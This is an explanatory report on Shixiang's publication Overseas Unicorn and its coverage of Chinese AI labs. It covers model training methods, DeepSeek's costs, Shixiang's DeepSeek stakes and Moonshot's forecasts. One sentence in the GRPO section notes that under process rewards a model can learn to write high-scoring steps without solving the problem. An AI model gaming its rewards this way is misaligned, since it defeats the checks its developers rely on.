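# Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) on China's AI labs: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

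## The publication, its owner and the labs it covers

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is the Chinese-language research publication of Shixiang (拾象), an investment firm in Beijing. It publishes long reports, interviews and a podcast, mostly about artificial intelligence companies and the people who run them. Since 2024, its coverage has included four Chinese developers of large AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. Shixiang also invests in AI companies, and in 2026 it bought a stake in DeepSeek.

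Li Guangmi, who runs the firm, joined Sequoia China's technology team after university in 2015 and founded Shixiang in late 2019. These dates come from F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an investor directory entry that relies on the firm's description of itself. According to the entry, Shixiang's clients are Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want stakes in technology companies around the world. That explains the publication's name, since investors call a private company worth more than a billion dollars a unicorn. Shixiang mostly buys shares in companies that are already large. F4 Fund puts Shixiang's assets at $1.5 billion and its staff at 11 to 50 people.

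Overseas Unicorn is the public part of Shixiang's in-house research and has published nearly 200 long reports. Li writes and speaks for it, often with Zhong Kaiqi, who leads the firm's AI research. The firm calls its method "research first" and holds that progress in AI capability matters more than anything else in the current technology cycle. Its writers therefore approach each lab already believing that the value lies at the frontier of capability.

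### Whose opinion an article records

Overseas Unicorn publishes four types of article on Chinese labs, and a quotation from the publication can mean something different in each. In a founder interview, the claims are the guest's. For example, the 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI records what Yang thought, or what he wanted investors and recruits to hear. The publication asked the questions and edited the conversation.

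Notes of private discussions are harder to attribute. On 26 January 2025 Li brought together dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners to discuss DeepSeek, and Overseas Unicorn then published a summary that named none of the speakers. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated it for the newsletter ChinaTalk, using machine translation for a long technical section in the middle. The summary has no single line of argument. It describes DeepSeek at one point as pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) without caring about a business model, and a few points later as having a very good business model. Presumably two people disagreed, but a reader cannot tell who they were, whether either had inside knowledge of DeepSeek, or whether either owned shares in a rival.

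Essays come closest to the publication's own views. A signed essay gives its author's opinion, while an unsigned one, such as the ten-point essay on DeepSeek that followed the notes, gives the house view. Event summaries condense what speakers said on stage, so the opinions are the speakers', though the editors chose what to keep.

### How developers build a language model

All four formats are written for readers who know how developers train these systems. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each step, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty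 of −log *p*, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The penalty is zero when the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Engineers count the computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pretraining at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

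A mixture of experts (MoE) reduces that computation. The designer splits much of the model into many smaller networks, called "experts", and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of them. N in the formula is then the number of parameters used for each token. If each token uses 10 billion of the 100 billion parameters, the computation falls to about a tenth. The model doesn't need less memory, because the machines must still hold all 100 billion.

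The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can process at once. A model with a long window can read a whole contract or novel. Processing such long texts takes a lot of computation because a standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text requires about four times as many comparisons.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Developers have used it to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

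Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It can give a developer some of a leading lab's capability without the expense of that lab's failed experiments, which makes it contentious in comparisons of Chinese and American labs. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The press often calls these models "open source", though their developers commonly don't release the training data. Releasing weights also puts a lab at a commercial disadvantage, because any cloud company can then compete with it by selling access to the model.

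### The four labs

Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had started in 2015. High-Flyer announced the name in May 2023, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), and Schneider and colleagues date the company to July of that year. DeepSeek became famous with V3, a general model released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. V4, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips and was then the largest open-weight model anyone had released, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). DeepSeek charges very little for access to its models and is far from covering its costs. *虚构的百亿份额* (邹 and 刘, 2026), an investigation for Caijing magazine, cites press reports of about 475 million yuan in revenue for the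 first seven months of 2026. In the same months, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan, some 23 times as much, on chips, servers and other computing infrastructure.

Moonshot AI, founded by Yang Zhilin in 2023, makes the Kimi assistant and the models behind it. *中国第二好”的投资人投了DeepSeek* (朱 and 梁, 2026) reports that Cao Xi of the investment firm Monolith, which put $30 million into Moonshot, was drawn by Yang's plan to pursue AGI and build consumer products along the way. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 came close to the best closed American models on some benchmarks in July 2026, and beat a few of them. 钛媒体's *对话叶奇意* reports that people began to speak of a "Kimi Moment", after the "DeepSeek moment" of early 2025. Investors valued the company at about $20 billion in the spring of 2026. By early September a broker was quoting 邹 and 刘 a valuation of $50 billion, but he was trying to sell older shares,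 and the high figure made his fees look small.

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai and names its models GLM, came out of Tsinghua University, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. It sells access to its models and also installs them on customers' own machines, which government bodies and state firms prefer for privacy. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!*, which draws on both companies' IPO filings, reports that 13.6% of Zhipu's income from these installations in the first nine months of 2025 came from telecommunications companies and 29.4% from other public-sector clients. State funds have backed the company heavily, and Tencent and Meituan also hold shares.

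MiniMax focuses on consumers. Its largest source of revenue is Talkie (Xingye in China), a companion app where people chat with invented characters. Talkie had around 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 5.6 million for MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, but the average Talkie customer spent only about $5 in that time. MiniMax owns no training clusters and rents computing power from cloud companies. Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from the computer-vision company SenseTime. Subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba invested before MiniMax went public, as did the game studio miHoYo.

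Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By early November, their shares had fallen more than 80% from their peaks, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家*.

### Shixiang's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no outside investors when Overseas Unicorn published its notes and essay on V3 and R1 in early 2025. Liang first opened the company to them in April 2026 and closed the round in June. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above 350 billion yuan, based on a stock-exchange disclosure by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. The round was small by American standards. Semafor compared it with recent rounds of $65 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI.

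Several published lists of the investors omit Shixiang. NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) names Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital, followed by "and others". *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), written for a Hangzhou news site, also omits Shixiang from its list of first-round investors.

Nearly all the outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, and the company registry shows who owns how much of it. Shixiang owns 5% of the partnership, according to a STAR Market Daily report carried in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The partnership owns 8.52% of DeepSeek, a figure that also appears in 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

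The amount Shixiang paid is less certain than the size of its stake. F4 Fund repeats a press figure of 1.5 billion yuan, and two calculations support it. Tencent reportedly paid about 10 billion yuan for a little over 33% of the partnership, which would make Shixiang's 5% worth about 1.5 billion. The partnership holds 8.52% of DeepSeek, so Shixiang's indirect holding is about 0.43%, which is also worth about 1.5 billion at Caixin's valuation.

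Shixiang then bought more of DeepSeek in its second round, which closed in the autumn of 2026. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, cites reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites registry records showing that a Shixiang fund holds 3.3479% of the second partnership. It also states outright that Shixiang took part in the earlier round, and quotes a person close to the deal who said that first-round investors had priority in the second.

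| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership's share of DeepSeek | 8.52% | 17.265% |
| Shixiang's share of the partnership | 5% | 3.3479% |
| Shixiang's indirect share of DeepSeek, by multiplication | 0.43% | 0.58% |
| Likely price, from Tencent's reported payment | about 1.5 billion yuan | about 3.5 billion yuan |

Together the two purchases would total about 5 billion yuan, or $740 million at Caixin's exchange rate. That is about half of the $1.5 billion that F4 Fund says Shixiang manages. The proportion could be lower if the firm raised new money for the purchases, but DeepSeek is still a large bet for a company of this size.

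The terms matter when reading anything Overseas Unicorn has published about DeepSeek since June 2026. Investors in the first partnership have no vote and cannot sell for five years. They receive preferential financial information, according to foreign press reports summarised by NextFin News. The publication's owner may therefore know things about DeepSeek that its readers do not, and it gains if others value the company more highly. A public offering would show fairly soon how highly other investors value DeepSeek. 刘 relays market talk that the company plans to file for a Shanghai listing at the end of 2026 and to list in 2027.

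None of this applies directly to the early 2025 coverage, which appeared more than a year before DeepSeek sought outside money. A weaker concern is that any firm hoping to invest one day had a reason to stay on good terms with Liang, who picked most of the first-round investors himself, according to 邹 and 刘. No evidence shows that this influenced what Overseas Unicorn wrote. Shixiang has other interests in the field. F4 Fund lists ByteDance, which develops models that compete with DeepSeek's, among its holdings but gives no purchase date. In the January 2025 notes, an unnamed speaker praised the research culture and business models of both companies.

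It is unclear whether Shixiang owns shares in Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. F4 Fund says the firm has invested in more than 20 private companies but names only ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek. ChinaTalk does not mention Shixiang among the backers of Zhipu and MiniMax, but it names only a few notable investors, so a small or indirect holding would not appear.

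## 2024: the interview with Moonshot's founder

Overseas Unicorn published its interview with Yang Zhilin on 21 February 2024, when Moonshot AI was less than a year old. ChinaTalk's English translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, gives that date and lists the interviewers as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi (presumably Li Guangmi). The conversation lasted two hours. Moonshot's product at the time was the Kimi chatbot, which accepted up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once.

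The editors opened their introduction with Yang's view that "lossless long context is everything", which they remembered better than anything else he said. They described him as a founder who truly understands large models and noted that many of his opinions went against the consensus, but they did not argue for his predictions themselves.

The interviewers' questions were more sceptical, beginning with whether a start-up with few chips could still train a leading model. Yang replied that computing power was necessary, but that better architectures and data could make it go further. He was "quite confident" that Moonshot could reach a model of 10²⁶ FLOPs within a year. The interviewers then estimated that OpenAI had at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its next model, and asked what Moonshot could do that OpenAI wouldn't. They did not ask where Moonshot would get its chips, and US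 export controls never came up.

Yang answered that much of the technology was still unsettled. OpenAI led in scaling up next-token prediction because it had invested in it for four or five years. But nobody had found a general way to represent every kind of information, from a book to a 3D world, or a way for models to keep improving without new human data. Progress on those problems would shape long context, planning and agents (systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps), so a start-up could still develop its own approach to them. Yang also wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's commercial sense.

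### Why long context came first

Yang based his case for long context on the history of language models. By his count, word2vec, a method from about ten years earlier, used a context of about five words. Recurrent networks extended that to about 20, an improved version called the LSTM to several dozen, and the transformer, the design behind current models, to several thousand. In 2024 the figure was in the hundreds of thousands. He concluded that each new architecture had essentially been a way to lengthen the context, and that a window of a billion tokens would solve today's problems. His history leaves out that transformers also let developers train much larger models on many chips in parallel.

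Yang used "lossless" in two senses. For Kimi, it meant that the chatbot could find and reason about specific details anywhere in a long text, such as a batch of 50 résumés. He also described learning as lossless compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. His example was an arithmetic sequence, which a perfect model can reconstruct from the first two numbers.

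The commercial argument was personalisation, which Yang considered the ultimate value of an AI product. Yang thought that fine-tuning a model for each person would eventually become unnecessary. A person's past conversations contain their preferences and corrections, so a model with a long enough window could read the whole history and follow it like a very long instruction. Instructions might grow from ten words to a million. When the interviewers objected that OpenAI had long context too, Yang replied that ChatGPT still gave much the same answer to the same prompt from one day to the next.

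The obvious difficulty is the amount of computation. In a standard transformer, going from a million tokens to Yang's billion would require a million times as many comparisons. Yang said that keeping a user's history in memory as a prefix could make it much cheaper to use, and the interviewers didn't challenge this. Moonshot later changed the architecture. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, three-quarters of the attention layers in Kimi K3 summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the text's length. The remaining layers work in the standard way, which takes more computation. Moonshot presumably kept them because a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of an ever longer text.

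Yang also suggested that context length followed a kind of Moore's law and would probably grow exponentially. Moonshot's announcement on 18 March 2024 that Kimi could handle two million characters seemed to support him (*The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs*, 2024). TMTPost noted that this was a tenfold increase in five months, though only in beta testing. But Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a window of one million tokens, which is half the 2024 figure even at one token per character. This comparison shows no exponential growth, though it is rough because the 2024 figure describes a chatbot in testing and the 2026 figure describes the model itself.

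### More capability from the same computation

The interviewers asked Yang about the view that a mixture of experts (MoE) isn't real scaling, and that only a larger dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) becomes more capable. Yang replied that the two designs follow different scaling laws. A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size, and MoE changes this relationship by allowing more parameters for the same number of FLOPs. He added that MoE alone wouldn't produce a model as good as GPT-4.

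Moonshot later measured the effect in small experiments reported in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). With the number of active parameters held fixed, each increase in the total number of experts lowered the error. A model with 48 times as many experts as each token used needed 1.69 times less computation to reach a given error than one with eight times as many. It needed only 1.15 times less than one with 32 times as many, so the gains were shrinking. Yang was right about the direction of the effect, and its size suggests he was also right not to rely on MoE alone.

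He also said that synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training, lets the amount of data grow while FLOPs stay constant. This claim is harder to follow, because by the formula C ≈ 6ND, training the same model on more tokens always takes more compute. It makes sense if synthetic text replaces repeated training on the same text. The Kimi Team tested this on Wikipedia text with an early version of K2. The model answered 23.76% of short factual questions correctly after training ten times on the original text, and 28.94% after training once on each of ten rephrased versions. Both took roughly the same amount of training, not counting the compute used to write the rephrased versions.

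Yang expected another source of data, the users, to matter more than the base model eventually. Labs need examples of what people prefer, which are scarce, but a popular product collects them constantly. He cited Midjourney, an image generator that he thought had outperformed larger-scale rivals by learning from its users. In language models he still saw the base model as far more important, because each new generation makes the data collected with the last one less useful. His forecast therefore depends on progress in base models slowing down. It hadn't slowed by July 2026, when the Kimi Team's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a scaling efficiency about 2.5 times that of K2, a model only a year older.

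### The forecast of 10²⁶ FLOPs

Yang's one-year deadline ran out in February 2025. Kimi K2 came out in July of that year, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

That is about 34 times less than he predicted, and below the range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ he gave for the best models of early 2024. The estimate covers only pretraining, but reinforcement learning would have had to use more than thirty times as much compute as pretraining to close the gap. Moonshot may have trained a larger model that it never released, though nothing suggests it did.

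Moonshot's next models came closer to the 10²⁶ FLOP Yang had expected by early 2025. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. That brings its total training compute to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, ten times as many as K2 used. If Moonshot trained K3 on twice as many tokens as K2, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of Yang's figure.

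K2 was still a strong model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 65.8% without extended reasoning, against 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 38.8% for a version of DeepSeek's V3. Yang was badly wrong about how much computation Moonshot would use, but he was closer to right that other improvements could get more out of it. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, explained the emphasis on efficiency in early 2026: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Fortune (2026), which quotes the remark, attributes the constraint to US export controls, which the 2024 interview doesn't discuss.

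It is unclear how much money Yang thought AGI would require. ChinaTalk's translation gives tens of billions of dollars, while another English version gives hundreds of billions.

### Self-generated data and the future of fine-tuning

Yang predicted that in 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would go into data the model had generated itself. By 2026, he said, a lab might use ten times as much computation to generate such data as to train the model. He thought this would solve the energy problem, because a lab can spread generation over many sites without needing one enormous cluster. That would make it easier to find the power, though total consumption would not fall.

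Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so using ten times as much computation for generation as for training means generating thirty tokens for every token of training. For a model of K2's size and training, that would be about 465 trillion tokens. Moonshot used synthetic text more cautiously in K2's pretraining. The Kimi Team rephrased each large body of text at most twice and called the wider use of synthetic data "an active area of investigation".

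Reinforcement learning is closer to what Yang described, and Moonshot used it heavily for K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model attempted tasks) across training and evaluation. Moonshot also trained nine specialised versions of the model and distilled them into one. Yang therefore anticipated an important change in training several months before the first reasoning models appeared. It is unknown whether self-generated data accounted for most of the computation, because the number of FLOPs Moonshot used in the sandboxes can't be determined from their count.

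Fine-tuning is still in use. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, lists supervised fine-tuning as the first stage after pretraining. Customers also fine-tune the finished model. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, rebuilt parts of its software to offer this. Research on fine-tuning continues too. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* appeared in October 2026.

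None of this quite refutes Yang, who gave no date and was talking about adapting a model to one person, which is a different problem from building a company a better coding agent. His view on personalisation has had some support, including from Yao Shunyu of Tencent on a panel that Li Guangmi moderated. In Geopolitechs' translation of the discussion, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Yao argues that a bigger model hardly improves the answer to "What should I eat today?", but that knowing the weather, the neighbourhood and last week's chat does.

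### From a chatbot to open agent models

Long context made Kimi famous soon after the interview. Liu (2026) recounts in the magazine Renwu that consumers flocked to it in early 2024, and investors began to speak of "Kimi concept stocks", listed companies loosely connected to the chatbot. Moonshot hoped for another surge at the Lunar New Year of 2025. Liu describes a long weekly meeting before the holiday at which about 20 young employees reported on advertising, publicity and user operations. In January 2025, the Center for Data Innovation (2025) still described lossless long context as the core of the business.

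By July the emphasis had changed. Moonshot released K2 as an open-weight model for agents. According to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment?"*, a Moonshot engineer wrote that the team wanted to move from "chat-first" to "artifact-first" interaction, in which the model delivers a finished piece of work. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* took K2 as proof that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese lab capable of such models. The later K2.5 could divide a task among up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel.

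Long context remained useful because an agent builds up a long record of what it has done. The Kimi Team gave K2 half as many attention heads (the units that compare tokens) as DeepSeek's V3. Doubling them would have reduced the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%. But Moonshot's advertising shifted to model size. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promotes the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model had.

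Open weights are somewhat at odds with Yang's belief in user data. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2. An investing newsletter's *Kimi K3* (2026) points out that Composer's users paid Cursor and that Cursor kept the record of their work. K2's licence required only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison 2026). *Kimi K3* interprets Kimi Code and Kimi Work, which Moonshot offered alongside K3, as an attempt to keep customers and their data in-house. If that is right, Moonshot had returned to the argument Yang made in 2024, but with office workers and programmers in place of the general public.

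Overseas Unicorn doesn't seem to have published a comparable interview or essay on K2, K2.5 or K3, though an untranslated one may exist.

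## Early 2025: explaining DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Overseas Unicorn responded with notes from a private discussion, which Li Guangmi held on 26 January, and a ten-point essay in February. The notes are mostly about how DeepSeek trained the models and how little computation it used. The essay is an attempt to explain why R1 caused such a stir and who would benefit from it.

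### The closed-door notes in Chinese and English

Shixiang's staff wrote up the discussion as 86 short points in 13 sections, and Tencent News published them early the next morning after light editing. Cosmia Nebula (2025), a pseudonymous translator, reproduces the Chinese text in *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek*. A disclaimer at the top describes the meeting as a private technical exchange that represents no person's or institution's position. The points mix published facts with hearsay and guesswork. One speaker had heard that Liang Wenfeng labelled training data himself, and another guessed at how R1 had become better with long texts.

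The English translations of the discussion differ somewhat. Schneider and colleagues published theirs two days after the meeting. Cosmia Nebula reused most of that translation but retranslated the 31 technical points. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* leaves out the organiser's name. Momentum Asia has a fourth version.

| | Chinese text | Schneider and colleagues | Geopolitechs | Momentum Asia |
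|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term effect on computing power | None | Questions "will remain" | Perhaps no drastic change | Computing power won't be a limit |
| How R1 changed the search for answers | From parallel to serial | Towards parallel | From parallel to serial | From parallel to serial |
| Context length reachable by ordinary methods | 10K | 20K | 10K | 10K |
| Training costs after R1 | Won't necessarily fall | Won't necessarily fall | Won't necessarily fall for "every other project" | No guarantee of a fall |
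| Guests | Dozens | Dozens | Dozens | More than 10 |

The first row matters most. The speaker went on to say that demand was strong and every company was short of chips, so he or she evidently meant that DeepSeek's efficiency would not reduce the need for them. Momentum Asia's wording suggests nearly the opposite, that chips would stop being scarce. The translators also had trouble with 推理, which can mean either reasoning or inference (running a finished model). In Momentum Asia's translation, a speaker claims that inference no longer needs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the speaker was actually talking about reasoning tasks.

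### The February 2025 essay

Coinlive carries an English version of the essay and credits it to "Overseas Unicorns", with no author or date. FiberMall, a vendor, reposted it as *Insights on DeepSeek and the New Era of AI* without even that credit. The essay probably appeared between 6 and 24 February, because it mentions Amazon's higher spending plans, announced on the first date, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the second. The author writes as "I" and describes half a month of thinking, so the opinions may be one person's, although the publication published them under its own name.

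Overseas Unicorn saw DeepSeek as the first to show publicly how to build a model like OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. In its view, DeepSeek had not invented a new way of building models.

### What V3 cost

The number that made headlines comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

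2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek stated in the same report that this left out its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

The number of GPU hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, which counts six operations per active parameter per token. It took 2.664 million of the GPU hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a well-run cluster.

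One speaker said that many of the techniques in DeepSeek's papers save hardware. For example, DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. The notes contrast this with American practice, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading US labs had trained in 8-bit for some time. They were more impressed by multi-head latent attention. While writing an answer, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's method compresses these results, cutting their memory use by about 93% and making the finished model much cheaper to run.

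The two sources disagree widely about how many chips DeepSeek had. According to the notes, it had 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s bought before the export ban. The speaker dismissed a claim by the head of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, that the number was 50,000. Five days later Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. They pointed out that the 50,000 include models made for China that are weaker than the H100, and that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer.

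V3's training run is consistent with either count. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would need about 57 days to complete the reported GPU hours. If it owned only 3,000, it had fewer than 1,000 left for other work during those eight weeks, plus its A100s. That would have been tight but possible for a lab that was also developing R1. The speaker relied on public information and DeepSeek's reputation for obeying export rules, so the low figure would leave out any chips DeepSeek had bought quietly. Patel and colleagues' figures are also estimates, and DeepSeek had not published a total.

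The $5.6 million is the rent for a single successful run and the $1.6 billion is the price of a whole fleet, so the two figures are compatible. Patel and colleagues compared quoting the headline figure to taking one item from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the product. Their argument about R1 was weaker. DeepSeek's paper on R1 did not mention how much computation it took, and they suspected that the number would have revealed a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek published the number in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the paper. R1 had taken about 147,000 H800 hours on top of V3, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That also leaves out failed experiments, but it is only about 5% of V3's figure.

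### The follower's discount

Several speakers thought DeepSeek's position as a follower explained much of its efficiency. One said AI progress stays flat and then jumps, like a step function, and estimated that a follower needs a tenth of the computation a pioneer does. The pioneer has to train many models to find out which ideas work, while a follower can skip most of the failures because it already knows that the goal is reachable and roughly what the result looks like. Another speaker warned that a lab with only 100 chips would probably make no progress, because each experiment would take too long.

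Nobody in the notes shows how they arrived at a tenth. Part of any such reduction comes from building the model later. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, or as much as tenfold according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. R1 came about four months after o1, and at those rates four months would cut the requirement by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.2. If DeepSeek really matched o1 with a tenth of the computation, most of the reduction came from imitation or better engineering. The claim can't be checked because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation o1 used.

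Another speaker argued that R1 did not mean training costs would fall. This was right for new frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released six months after R1, took about as much computation to pretrain as V3, and Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as V3. But Patel and colleagues expected the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability to keep falling, perhaps by another factor of five before the end of 2025.

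### How DeepSeek trained R1

What struck one speaker most was neither the low cost nor the open weights, but that DeepSeek had apparently done without SFT on reasoning tasks. This is true of R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek described alongside R1. The researchers took V3's pretrained base model and applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that set out the reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer during training without any examples to imitate. But they were often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

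1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand long worked examples.
2. It applied RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000.
4. It applied RL again, this time also rewarding answers that a model of human preferences rated as helpful and harmless.

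The notes are mostly right about this, including the size of the dataset and the return to the base model in the third stage. But they wrongly describe the model that generated the examples as a product of RL from human feedback. Its rewards at that point still came from fixed rules, and training used human preferences only at the end. Momentum Asia adds an error by limiting SFT to the third stage, although its translation later mentions the earlier examples.

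The speakers were also wary of process rewards, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. A model can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. DeepSeek had this problem, and the R1 paper lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts.

### GRPO and the need for a strong base model

DeepSeek's RL method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each gets a reward *r*. The training program then works out how far each reward lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

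A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

It makes the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. To keep training stable, it limits the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version. Older methods usually train a second large model to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

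Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets about +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

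This is why a speaker described a sufficiently clever base model as the essence of GRPO. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will produce at least one right answer in about 81% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. V3's base model was already right 15.6% of the time on the AIME. DeepSeek also tried large-scale RL on a much smaller base model, with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on the same test. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned that base model on R1's 800,000 examples, it reached 72.6%. The February essay took a similar view of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attributing its strength in coding to RL work on the base model, though this was a guess from outside the company.

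### Did reinforcement learning make the model more capable?

A more sceptical speaker thought that RL had only made R1 choose its answers more accurately. The speaker compared R1 to "Consensus 32", in which a model answers a question 32 times and the most common answer is used, and argued that R1 had replaced the 32 parallel attempts with one very long one. In the speaker's view, this made problems easier but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

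Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt looks unable to solve it when it gets one try, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 tries. If RL raises the 2% to 60%, the model has become far more reliable on a problem it could already solve occasionally.

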